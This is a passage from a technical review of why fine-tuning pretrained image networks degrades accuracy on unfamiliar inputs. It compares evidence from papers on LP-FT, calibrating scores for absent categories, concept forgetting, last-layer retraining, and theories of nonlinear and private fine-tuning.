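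To separate the claims, freeze the fine-tuned features and train a new head on labelled data that include unfamiliar inputs. Then do exactly the same over the pretrained features and compare. It helps to fit the new head twice, once on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data and once on unfamiliar data alone:

| New head fitted on unfamiliar data alone | New head fitted on the mixture | Diagnosis |
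|---|---|---|
| At least as accurate as over pretrained features | At least as accurate as over pretrained features | The features are fine and the original head misread them |
| At least as accurate | Less accurate | The features are inconsistent |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | The features have lost information |

Most of the published evidence covers only part of this test.

### How far the features move

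The direct evidence for distortion in the 2022 paper is a measurement of distance. Kumar and colleagues took held-out images, computed each image's features before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the straight-line distance between the two. The distances here are multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | FT, familiar | FT, unfamiliar | Unfamiliar as a share of familiar | LP-FT, familiar | LP-FT, unfamiliar |
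|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 85% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 160.0 | 77% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Satellite images | 4.87 | 5.62 | 115% | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The features of unfamiliar images mostly moved less than those of familiar ones, as the theory predicts, but they still moved at least three quarters as far. That is a poor fit for a theory that allows no movement outside the training span. The theory could still hold if images of polar bears lie mostly inside the span of images of black bears, but then the part outside the span, which is supposed to cause the loss of accuracy, must be small.

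The 90% confidence intervals for the two distances don't overlap, so the features of African and European satellite images did move further than those of North American ones. This difference could still leave one head unable to work for both groups, but nothing in the proof explains why the African and European features would move further.

Under LP-FT, the distances moved by familiar and unfamiliar features became more similar on two datasets and less similar on the other two. Unfamiliar features moved about 95% as far as familiar ones on DomainNet and the satellite images, about 82% as far on Living-17 and roughly two thirds as far on Entity-30. LP-FT reduced both movements, which should help whether the danger is destruction or inconsistency, so we can't infer from its success which of them occurs.

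Distance is also a crude measure of harm. If fine-tuning rotated every feature vector in the same way, all the distances would be large, but a new head would undo the change completely. A small movement could also erase the one difference that separates two categories. DomainNet's distances may be so large partly because it was the only one of these four datasets for which the network started from CLIP weights. The distances are in raw feature units, which need not be comparable between networks.

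### When only the output scores are wrong

*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* provides strong evidence that fine-tuning can leave features intact, or even improve them, though for a different kind of unfamiliar input. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took classifiers that already recognised many categories and fine-tuned them in a new visual style, using only some of those categories. They then tested the classifiers on all the categories in the new style.

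One experiment fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 100 kinds of object and tested it on 200. Another did the same with sketches, training on 500 of 1,000 categories. Other experiments used Office-Home, which has 65 categories of object in four styles, and eight datasets from the VTAB benchmark, for which the starting network was CLIP.

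Accuracy on the categories absent from the training data fell sharply, in what looks like a typical case of forgetting. On the two ImageNet sets, it dropped from 23.8% to 3.5% on average, while accuracy on the categories in the training data rose from 23.5% to 81.3%.

To test the features without the head, Mai and colleagues used a nearest-class-mean classifier, which averages the features of some held-out images from each category and assigns a new image to the category with the closest average. By this measure, fine-tuning improved the features of categories absent from fine-tuning, raising accuracy on them from 32.5% to 50.5% on the ImageNet sets and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home.

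So the fault lay in the head's output scores. Let $U$ be the set of absent categories and $c$ one of them. The probability that the network gives to $c$ splits into two factors:

$$p(c \mid x) = p(U \mid x)\; p(c \mid U, x).$$

The factor on the right, which measures how well the model picks the correct category from among the absent ones, improved in the first few passes through the data and then stayed stable. The factor $p(U \mid x)$, the probability that the image belongs to any absent category, dropped sharply.

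Every fine-tuning step lowers the scores of all the categories missing from the training data, because no training image belongs to them. Each step also changes the head weights of these categories in nearly the same direction, so their order stays the same. For example, if the training data contains only vehicles, a cartoon of a dog still scores higher as a dog than as a cat, but it scores even higher as a truck.

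The correction adds one constant, $\gamma$, to the score of every absent category before picking the highest. Mai and colleagues tried two ways of choosing $\gamma$ without any images of absent categories. One uses the average gap, on the training images, between the scores of absent categories and those of incorrect categories from the training set. The other splits the training categories into pretend-present and pretend-absent groups and picks the $\gamma$ that balances accuracy between them. They also used the test data to find the best $\gamma$, which shows the most this correction could achieve.

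| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet sets: absent | ImageNet sets: all | VTAB: absent | VTAB: all | Office-Home: absent | Office-Home: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.8 | 23.6 | 57.4 | 58.3 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 3.5 | 43.3 | 39.1 | 62.8 | 22.4 | 53.5 |
| Constant from the average gap | 30.5 | 55.9 | 48.2 | 66.8 | 44.9 | 65.0 |
| Constant from the pretend split | 54.0 | 57.1 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 63.1 | 72.2 |
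| Best constant on test data | 47.6 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |

Correcting the network with a single constant recovers everything that fine-tuning seemed to have erased, but choosing that constant blind is less reliable. On VTAB, the pretend split produced a constant so large that overall accuracy fell below that of the uncorrected network.

Mai and colleagues explain the better features with a two-layer linear network, essentially the model from the 2022 proof. One step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ training inputs $x_i$ changes the features $Bx$ of any other input $x$ like this:

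$$Bx \;\leftarrow\; Bx - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} g_i\,(x_i^\top x),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of $x_i$. If $x$ is at right angles to every training input, every product $x_i^\top x$ is zero and the features don't move, which is the unchanged-features result of the 2022 proof. If $x$ overlaps with some training inputs, its features move in the same direction as theirs. Kumar and colleagues worry about the inputs that get left behind, whereas Mai and colleagues point out that similar inputs are carried along, and that this helps when the whole style has shifted. They add that inputs which have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so their products can't be negative either, and exact right angles are presumably rare.

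The gains shrink when the absent categories have little in common with the trained ones, such as when the network trains only on dogs or only on animals and the absent categories include televisions and trucks. They are also smaller when the training set covers very few categories. Plain gradient descent with momentum worked well across a wide range of settings, but optimisers like Adam did noticeably worse unless the learning rate and weight decay were small.

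The test images here have the same style as the training images and differ only in category, unlike the distribution shift in the satellite example. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, every category is present in training and the images change, so there are no missing categories whose scores could be corrected by adding one constant. The network in the missing-category experiments also started with a working head for all the categories, so the 2022 theorem wouldn't predict much damage.

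Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP networks on one ImageNet variant and tested them on the others, where accuracy fell by an average of 38 points. The calibration explanation could matter here, because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If a network trained on it still had to choose among all 1,000 at test time, lowered scores for the 800 missing categories would account for some of the loss.

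Mai and colleagues also tested the opposite remedy, freezing the head and training only the layers below. On Office-Home, nearest-class-mean accuracy for absent categories fell from 73.7% in the pretrained network to 69.5%. They hypothesize that training has to lower the scores of absent categories, and that with the head frozen it can do so only by changing the features. So a head that already fits the features doesn't always protect them, at least when it is frozen.

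### When the features do get worse

Fine-tuning can also cost a network some of what its features encoded. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, fine-tuned CLIP on one image dataset and then asked how well its features served other datasets. They fitted a fresh linear probe on each of those datasets, before and after fine-tuning, and took the difference in accuracy:

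$$\Delta = A(\text{fine-tuned features}, D) - A(\text{pretrained features}, D).$$

$D$ is a dataset not used in fine-tuning. Because the probe is refitted each time, a negative $\Delta$ can't come from a head that no longer matches the features. It means the features themselves have become less useful, at least to a linear head.

They call a negative value concept forgetting, and they found it with all six established fine-tuning methods that they tried. Their fix adds a penalty to the training loss for moving the features:

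$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left\|\Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\right\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi_{\theta_0}$ and $\Phi_\theta$ are the pretrained and current features, joined from several layers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments compared this penalty with an older one on moving the weights, and both methods started from a probed head. The table gives the average change in probe accuracy, in points, on the datasets that the network did not train on.

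| Fine-tuning data | FT | LP-FT | Weight penalty | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | −11.1 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −8.8 | −6.0 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| German traffic signs | −5.9 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | −5.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Average over ten datasets | −4.4 | −2.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

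The feature penalty barely reduced accuracy on the task itself. A probe on the network's own task averaged 91.7% across the ten datasets, compared with 91.9% for full fine-tuning.

The heads in the FT column started from CLIP's encoding of the category names rather than from random weights. That encoding already classifies many images well, yet the features still got worse, so an untrained head can't be the only cause. Training the head first, which should help if the head is the cause, reduced the average loss by only about 40%.

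When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite photographs, the features of unrelated images, such as traffic signs, also drifted from their pretrained values. Penalising feature movement on only the satellite photographs kept the traffic-sign features close to where they began. The two sets of features would be nearly independent in the linear model, but a deep network computes both with the same weights.

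After fine-tuning on ImageNet, larger networks lost less probe accuracy on other datasets. Across five datasets, the average loss was 2.3 points for a large CLIP vision transformer and 3.0 for the ViT-B/32 version. DINOv2, an image network pretrained without captions, showed the same pattern, losing 1.9 points in the large version and 2.7 in the smaller one.

Mukhoti and colleagues and Mai and colleagues both test the features with a fresh classifier and reach opposite conclusions, but their results conflict less than their titles do because they test on different kinds of unfamiliar data. In Mai and colleagues' experiments, the categories missing from the training data shared its style, and the features improved. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, a network fine-tuned on house numbers got worse at textures and satellite scenes, which have nothing to do with house numbers. The African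 images in the satellite example fall somewhere in between, because they share a task with the training data but look different.

The damage to the features looks like the smaller problem, though the experiments aren't directly comparable. Refitted probes lost about 4 points on average in CLIP, and 11 at worst, whereas the uncorrected heads in Mai and colleagues' experiments lost between 18 and 43 points on absent categories.

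### Retraining only the last layer

If a failing network's features still contain the information it needs, replacing the head should repair it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried this on networks that had learned a misleading cue. One test case is Waterbirds, a set of artificial images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In the training data, nearly all waterbirds appear over water and nearly all landbirds over land, so a network can classify most of the images from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird over land.

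A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these images classified 98.1% correctly on average, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the head with a new one trained on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each combination. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while the average fell to 94.2%. They also tested photographs of celebrities, where the model must identify blond hair and few of the blond people are men. There, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gains on two text tasks were 9 and 15 points.

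Even under more extreme training, the network learned features for recognising the birds, although it relied mostly on the scenery. When every waterbird in the training data appeared over water and every landbird over land, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. The same network scored 94% on the same birds against a plain grey background, about as good as a network trained on balanced data.

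Retraining the head has limits. In a set of images that paired an easy cue (a handwritten 0 or 1) with a hard one (a photograph of a car or truck), and where the two always agreed, a new head couldn't recover the hard cue well. Head retraining also did little for ImageNet-R, where the drawing style changes. A standard ImageNet network got 23.8% there, a new head trained partly on stylised images got 27.2%, and retraining the whole network on the same images got 27.6%. The new head therefore achieved nearly all of the modest gain from retraining the whole network.

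Kirichenko and colleagues studied failures caused by spurious correlations, not by feature distortion. They also compared two heads on the same fine-tuned features, so their results leave open whether the pretrained features would have done just as well with a head trained on balanced data.

### The same head on both sets of features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran something very close to the deciding experiment. They used DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks in which a network trains on several visual domains, such as photographs, clip art and paintings, and faces a new one at test time. Their steps were:

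1. Fine-tune a ResNet-50 on the training domains only, and freeze its features.
2. Train a new linear head on data from both the training domains and the test domain, holding out the test images themselves.
3. Do the same over the pretrained features, without fine-tuning.
4. Separately, train a whole network on all the domains, which shows how accurate a network could be if there were no shift.

They call using the test domain "cheating" because nobody deploying the network would have its labels. But it is appropriate for diagnosing whether the features are damaged or the head misreads them.

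The new head beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to the network that had trained on every domain from the start, though it fell about 5 points short on a few domains. The same head over the pretrained features did not reliably do well. So on these benchmarks, fine-tuning improved the features for the unseen domain, and one head could handle both familiar and unfamiliar data. This matches the top row of the table above, where the features are fine and the original head misreads them.

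This is the best evidence against both versions of distortion, but it has two weaknesses. The distortion hypothesis assumes good pretrained features, and the poor results for the pretrained features suggest that this ResNet-50's features weren't good enough for these domains, which left fine-tuning a lot to improve. The networks also trained on several domains at once, which probably makes the features more consistent than training on North America alone would.

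Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a separate ideal head for each domain and measured how closely the heads' directions matched, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated. The average similarity was 0.59 to 0.69 on Office-Home, 0.78 to 0.86 on a second benchmark and only 0.20 to 0.44 on a third. The ideal head evidently differs between domains. But with thousands of features, heads that point in different directions can make similar predictions, and a single head can still work well across domains. Without the same measurement on pretrained features, the results also can't show that fine-tuning made the heads diverge.

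Finding that joint head without labels from the new domain is much harder. Rosenfeld and colleagues' method first shifts and rescales each domain's features to have the same mean and spread, then fits a single head. Accuracy rose by about 3 points on every Office-Home domain, but on another benchmark it rose on two domains and fell on two. The method did not recover most of the 10 to 15 points. A person who has only North American labels therefore gains little from knowing that the African information is still in the features.

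### Newer networks

*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) applies parts of this test to vision-language-action models, which control robots by turning camera images and instructions into movements. It fits linear probes to the frozen features to read the positions of the robot's gripper and the object it is handling. Probes trained on familiar scenes read the gripper's position accurately on familiar scenes but did much worse on unfamiliar ones. The paper also refits probes on the unfamiliar scenes and concludes that the information may still be accessible there but misaligned.

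Inconsistent features would produce this pattern. But the gripper is the easy case because the model receives the robot's joint readings as input, so the object's position is a better test of the model's visual features. A drop between familiar and unfamiliar scenes also may not come from fine-tuning, since pretrained features could show the same drop.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) applies the same logic to federated learning. It compares the model's own head with a probe trained on the frozen features, and separately retrains the head on only 200 images, 20 per category. As the title indicates, it favours misaligned features over lost ones as the explanation. The accuracy drop in that setting comes from averaging the weights of models trained on different data, which is a different problem from fine-tuning under a shift.

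For CLIP and DINOv2, the closest experiment to the full test is still the probe comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, which includes the pretrained baseline but tests on different tasks rather than the same task under a shift. The missing experiment would need little compute. It would train a new head on each of the fine-tuned CLIP networks behind the three largest gaps of 2022, on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, using a mixture of the old and new images, and train a matching head on the original CLIP features.

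## Does the argument hold in nonlinear networks that must learn something new?

Kumar and colleagues proved their theorem for a linear network and assumed that pretraining had already found nearly every feature the new task needs. Image classifiers aren't linear, and people often fine-tune because the new task needs features that pretraining didn't supply. For example, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs may have no feature for the layout of an oil refinery seen from above. Several theories published since 2022 cover parts of this problem. They mostly agree that fine-tuning can spoil pretrained features, but disagree about why and about whether training the head first is enough to prevent the damage.

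### What the linear proof leaves out

The simplest nonlinear network has one hidden layer of ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Each hidden unit has its own weights $w_i$ and produces one feature, $\sigma(w_i^\top x)$. The head's weight on that feature is $a_i$.

Only one of the 2022 proof's two facts about training fully holds here. Gradient descent still changes each $w_i$ by adding scaled training inputs to it, so the features of an input at right angles to all the training inputs still don't change. This fails with a second hidden layer, because that layer's inputs have passed through a ReLU and are rarely at exact right angles to each other.

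The proof also relies on the matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$ staying constant under gradient flow. In a ReLU network, only its diagonal stays constant, so $a_i^2 - \|w_i\|^2$ is fixed for each feature $i$. The last step of the proof multiplies the whole matrix by the ideal head, so it needs the off-diagonal entries to stay constant too. A head weight and its feature still have to grow together in size, but the lower bound on the error no longer follows.

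The equation also assumes that both layers learn at the same speed. If the layer below the head has a learning rate $\rho$ times the head's, then raising a squared head weight by 1 raises the squared length of the feature's weights by only $\rho$. This makes a big difference in the earlier two-coordinate example, where the right rule is $(1, 1)$ and training starts from a zero head:

| Learning rate below the head, relative to the head's | Final rule | Error outside the training span |
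|---|---|---|
| Equal | (1, 0.625) | 0.375 |
| One tenth | (1, 0.875) | 0.125 |
| One thousandth | (1, 0.998) | 0.002 |

That fits the result on Living-17, where a tenfold learning rate for the head recovered some of the accuracy that full fine-tuning had lost.

The missing feature is a bigger problem for the theory. The 2022 lower bound gives no useful guarantee if the pretrained features are far from what the task needs. Linear probing also fails, because a linear head can't use a feature that the pretrained network lacks. Neural tangent kernel analyses can't describe how the network learns a new feature, because they use a linear approximation around the pretrained weights.

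### Learning one missing feature

Boursier and Flammarion analyse the smallest version of the problem. Each input is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the right answer is a sum of $m+1$ ReLU features:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} \sigma(x^\top w_i^*).$$

Pretraining has found $m$ of these features exactly. The network has one spare hidden unit, which points in a random direction and has a very small length $\alpha$. Pretraining with weight decay leaves an unused unit in roughly this state. Fine-tuning has to turn the spare unit towards the missing direction, $w_{m+1}^*$, without distorting the other $m$ features.

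They train the network on two timescales. The head learns so much faster than the hidden layer that it is always at its best values for the current features:

$$\dot W = -\nabla_W \hat L\bigl(a(W), W\bigr), \qquad a(W) = \arg\min_a \hat L(a, W),$$

where $W$ holds all the hidden weights and $\hat L$ is the average squared error on the training data.

The pretrained features barely move under these dynamics. If the head is already at its best values, the remaining errors on the training data can't be correlated with any feature's output, because otherwise the head could reduce them further. The length of $w_i$ changes in proportion to that correlation, so it stays fixed and only the direction of $w_i$ can change.

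The vector $w_i$ turns at a rate proportional to $1/\|w_i\|^2$. A very short $w_i$ contributes only if its head weight is large, which makes its gradient large. The same gradient also turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one. So a unit 1,000 times shorter than the others turns about a million times faster, other things being equal. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the spare unit finishes turning before the others have moved.

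Their main theorem says that the spare unit then finds the missing feature. With all vectors scaled to length 1, so that a product of 1 means the same direction,

$$w_{m+1}(t)^\top w_{m+1}^* \ge 1 - e^{-c(t - Cm)} \quad \text{for } t \ge Cm,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, if there are at least $C(d + \ln(1/\delta))$ training examples. The constants $c$ and $C$ are unspecified.

The number of examples the pretrained network needs depends on the input size $d$ but not on the number of features $m$ it already has. Learning everything from scratch would take at least on the order of $md$ examples. With $m = 20$ and $d = 500$, a fresh network must learn 10,500 hidden weights, while the pretrained one must learn only 500.

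The delay of $Cm$ comes from the head. At first, the old features substitute for the missing one, so the head gives the spare unit little weight. For $m = 20$, unlimited data and a spare unit orthogonal to every needed feature, the formulas give the spare unit a starting head weight of about 0.04 and each old feature about 1.04. The correct weight for each is 1.

The theorem assumes that the $m+1$ features are at right angles to each other, an assumption Boursier and Flammarion think they could relax. A second condition, that $d$ is at least $Cm^2\ln(1/\delta)$, looks harder to avoid. Training can converge to a wrong solution, and a spare unit that starts too closely aligned with the old features may end up at one. A random direction is nearly at right angles to all the old features only if $d$ is large compared with $m^2$. If the constant were 1, a layer with 2,048 features would need inputs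 with more than four million coordinates, about 28 times as many as a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has. Adding more spare units might help, because only one needs a good start, but Boursier and Flammarion haven't proved that.

### Why LP-FT only delays the distortion

They also ran a simulation with 20 old features, 500 input coordinates and 4,000 training examples. The true features pointed in random directions instead of exactly at right angles to each other. The two-timescale runs used a learning rate of 0.01 for the head and 0.00001 for the hidden layer. They compared these runs with linear probing, full fine-tuning, LP-FT, and full fine-tuning with a penalty on moving the hidden weights away from their pretrained values.

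Every method except linear probing got its training error to nearly zero, so the differences on new data come from which solution each method found. A network with random starting weights also fitted the training data, but its test error was too large to show on the plots.

LP-FT did well early on, reaching its lowest test error at about epoch 160 (160 passes through the data), but its error then rose. Full fine-tuning followed the same pattern and ended with a higher error. Two-timescale training and the penalty reached the lowest test error but needed far more epochs. Linear probing's error never fell below a certain level.

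Boursier and Flammarion measure distortion by fitting a new head to the fine-tuned hidden layer on data from the *pretraining* task and recording the squared error, much as Mukhoti and colleagues refitted probes on CLIP's features. LP-FT had about as much distortion as full fine-tuning, and two-timescale training had almost none. Because the head is refitted, a high error means that the features have lost information, at least about the old task, rather than that the head misreads them.

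The distortion is hard to see in the weights. The old features kept a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with their original directions, an angle of about 4 degrees, but this small rotation was enough to hurt predictions. At epoch 160, LP-FT had not yet learned the missing feature. By epoch 5,000 it had partly learned it, but its test error had risen because the old features had rotated in the meantime.

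Their explanation is that the probed head is optimal only while the new feature is missing. Its weights on the old features include the compensation described above, which has to disappear as the spare unit learns the new feature. LP-FT updates both layers at the same rate in its second stage, so the old features change while the head readjusts. In two-timescale training, the head starts with the same compensation but can readjust while the old features barely change.

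I doubt the head's readjustment is the full explanation, since a correction of about 4% seems too small to cause as much distortion as a random head does.

The missing feature also leaves an error on the training data, and training to reduce that error changes the old features as well as the spare unit. With 4,000 examples and 10,500 hidden weights, slight changes in the direction of the old features can probably remove much of the error. Ren and colleagues wanted some error left after head training so that the features would adapt. Here, that remaining error helps the spare unit learn but also disturbs the features that were already right.

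None of this contradicts the 2022 LP-FT results, because Kumar and colleagues used held-out familiar data to choose when to stop training. Doing the same in the simulation would have stopped LP-FT near epoch 160, before the damage occurred but also before the network learned the missing feature.

We can learn little about unfamiliar data from the simulation, because its test inputs come from the same Gaussian distribution as the training inputs. The 4,000 random inputs also span all 500 dimensions, so nothing lies outside the training span and the 2022 theorem doesn't apply. The simulation does show that a pretrained network can overfit a small dataset by spoiling features it already had, and that slowing the hidden layer's learning prevents this.

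The setup is also small and idealized, with 21 hidden units and old features that start out perfect. In a more realistic run, Boursier and Flammarion pretrained a 100-unit network on a task with 20 features, then fine-tuned it on a task that needed 10 of those features and a new one. This took more data (8,000 examples) and more epochs. Two-timescale training and the penalty again learned the new feature with little distortion. Full fine-tuning and LP-FT both distorted the old features, though LP-FT distorted them less.

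The penalty worked well partly because they applied it only to the hidden weights. A tiny spare unit could then turn in any direction while adding almost nothing to the penalty, and the head could scale it up afterwards. Penalising the head too made the results much worse. They also expect the penalty to hinder learning when a task needs small changes to the old features.

### Fine-tuning with privacy noise

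A separate line of work blames the random head for damage to networks trained on private data, such as medical records. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained network. If two datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, a training method $A$ has to satisfy

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible outcomes. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the feature error in the 2022 theorem.) The usual training method caps the size of each example's gradient, which is known as clipping, and adds random noise of scale $\sigma$ to the average.

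Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*, study the same two-layer linear network as the 2022 proof, trained by gradient flow with added noise and no clipping. They assume at least as many training examples as input coordinates, spread evenly over every direction. So here too no input lies outside the span of the training data, and their results concern error on the training data.

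Noise disturbs the conserved quantity. Each feature has $d$ noisy weights in $B$ but only one in the head, so $vv^\top - BB^\top$ drifts steadily on average. If the noise on the head is $\sqrt d$ times larger, the average stays constant again, and with this version they could derive upper limits on the training loss. After long training, the limits are

$$\text{LP: } \gamma + k\sigma^2, \qquad \text{FT: } \sigma^2\,\frac{(1+d)\,\|X^\top Y\| + d}{k\beta - 1 - \sqrt2\,\sigma^2(1+d)}.$$

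$\gamma$ is the lowest loss a probe can reach on the pretrained features, $k$ is the number of features, and $\beta$ is the variance of the random head's starting weights. Without noise, the limit for full fine-tuning falls to zero and the probe's falls to $\gamma$. Noise raises the probe's loss in proportion to the $k$ weights it trains, and raises the loss of full fine-tuning by an amount that grows with the input dimension.

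Linear probing has the smaller upper limit if $\gamma$ is small enough. How small depends on the sizes involved, and the assumptions also cap the noise. With 100 features, 10,000 coordinates and a right rule that is exactly linear, the pretrained features would have to capture well over 99% of the variation in the answers. Even then, as Ke and colleagues point out, comparing two upper limits can't prove that one method beats another.

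They do get a testable prediction from the limits: full fine-tuning should be best with little noise, LP-FT with moderate noise and linear probing with a lot. Here are the results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with LP-FT splitting its ten epochs evenly between the two stages:

| Noise scale $\sigma$ | LP (%) | LP-FT (%) | FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
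| 0.1 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 0.3 | 61.1 | 66.1 | 53.3 |
| 0.5 | 61.1 | 60.8 | 40.7 |
| 1.0 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 30.9 |

The order changes as predicted here and in most of their other settings. One exception was a small vision transformer fine-tuned on STL, where LP-FT was slightly ahead of full fine-tuning even without noise (96.8% against 96.2%).

These numbers don't show that a misaligned head causes the loss. Full fine-tuning adds noise to about 25.6 million weights at every step, while a probe adds it only to the head, so full fine-tuning would probably lose more accuracy even if it started with a perfect head. LP-FT exposes the lower layers to noise for only half the epochs, which may be why it does better. The probe loses 21 points between no noise and a little noise, then hardly anything as the noise grows tenfold. Something other than the noise, perhaps the private procedure's clipping,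 seems to cause most of that drop, and the theory doesn't include clipping.

The published version, *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2025), attributes feature distortion more directly to the misalignment between the pretrained layers and the random head. It adds upper and lower bounds on the training loss for two-layer ReLU networks, though these rely on an approximation. This extends the 2022 explanation to a nonlinear network, but only for training loss, not accuracy on unfamiliar data.

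The choice of settings may matter as much as the method. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Private Fine-Tuning Resist Differential Privacy Noise?*, fine-tuned vision transformers on part of CIFAR-10 and found that noise could badly degrade the features when the settings were poor but had a limited effect when they were well chosen.

### The scale of the starting weights

Fine-tuning can also lose the benefit of pretraining for reasons fixed before fine-tuning began. Anguita and colleagues study diagonal networks, which have one pair of weights per input coordinate. Training these networks in effect picks the rule with the lowest penalty among those that fit the data, and the starting weights determine the penalty.

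Suppose the only training input is $(1, 2)$, with answer 2, and pretraining gave the two coordinates coefficients of 4 and 1. Any rule $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ with $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$ fits. The three extreme cases of the theory choose very different ones:

| Behaviour in fine-tuning | Penalty | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses what pretraining learned and adapts little | Each squared coefficient, divided by the size of its pretrained value | (1, 0.5) |
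| Ignores pretraining and spreads weight widely | Squared coefficients | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Ignores pretraining and prefers few coordinates | Absolute coefficients | (0, 1) |

A very large new head leads to the middle row. In the private setting, a larger random head gives full fine-tuning a better guarantee on how quickly the training loss falls. The two results are compatible because the first is about which solution training finds.

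Ideally, fine-tuning would reuse old coordinates fully while picking only a few of them, but Anguita and colleagues prove that no starting weights give the full strength of both, though intermediate settings give some of each. The most useful setting to adjust is the size of the early layers' weights relative to the later layers' *before pretraining*. Smaller early weights let the network learn more during fine-tuning, which helps when the new task needs only a few of the old coordinates and hurts when it needs all of them. If pretraining had limited data, smaller early weights can help even when the task needs all the old coordinates, because the network has to correct features that pretraining got slightly wrong.

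Lippl and Lindsey had already worked out one important case in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023), where pretraining starts from extremely small weights and fine-tuning starts from a zero head. Coordinates that pretraining used heavily get a penalty like the one in the first row of the table, and coordinates that it never used get a penalty like the one in the last row. So the network reuses old features readily and adds new ones sparingly.

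To test their theory on a real network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of CIFAR-100's categories and fine-tuned it on the other two, using fifty random splits. Shrinking the early layers before pretraining improved accuracy, although the amount of shrinking made no consistent difference. Enlarging all the weights lowered accuracy, while shrinking the head after pretraining raised it at intermediate sample sizes.

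These results are for accuracy on familiar data, so they don't test the 2022 claim directly. They do limit what it can explain, because two networks with equally good features and heads could fine-tune quite differently depending on how their layers were scaled earlier. Someone who downloads a pretrained network can't change that scaling, but can start with a small head.

### Very wide networks

The last of these theories keeps nonlinear units and makes the network infinitely wide, so that its average behaviour is predictable. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) uses one parameter to set how strongly the features change during pretraining and another to set how strongly they change on the new task. The paper uses "fine-tuning" for the case where the second parameter is zero, which this report calls linear probing.

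In the linear version with unlimited pretraining data, probing on pretrained features is never worse than starting fresh. Let $\nu$ be the number of new training examples divided by the number of input coordinates, and let $\chi$ measure how strongly pretraining amplified the direction it learned. If the old and new tasks are identical, the test error is

$$\frac{1-\nu}{(1+\chi\nu)^2},$$

compared with $1-\nu$ for a fresh network. With half as many examples as coordinates and $\chi = 1$, that is 0.22 instead of 0.5.

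With limited pretraining data, the network also amplifies noise, and probing can do worse than starting fresh. In the extreme case, pretraining changes the features so strongly that only one direction is left. If the overlap between that direction and the new task is 0.8, the error from probing cannot fall below $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, however many new examples there are. Linear probing hit the same limit in the simulation with a missing feature, and the remedy is again to let the features change.

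When both parameters are nonzero, stronger feature learning on the new task speeds up early learning but makes the network forget more of the old task. In one example, the old task was a linear function and the new task was its square, with 100 new training examples. An intermediate setting gave the best result on both tasks. On two new CIFAR-10 categories with 200 examples, the pretrained network had lower test error than one trained from scratch at all settings tested.

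The head in these equations carries over from pretraining instead of starting at random, but forgetting still happens. Lauditi and colleagues therefore agree with Boursier and Flammarion that a network that must learn something new can damage its old features even if its head initially fitted them well. The 2022 theorem doesn't cover this possibility.

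## What have later image experiments found?

Since 2022, researchers have repeated the comparison on images with other networks, other optimisers and much less data. LP-FT usually beats full fine-tuning on unfamiliar images, but the results range from a 35-point lead to a slight loss. Some of the largest leads occur where full fine-tuning went badly.

### A re-run with more tests

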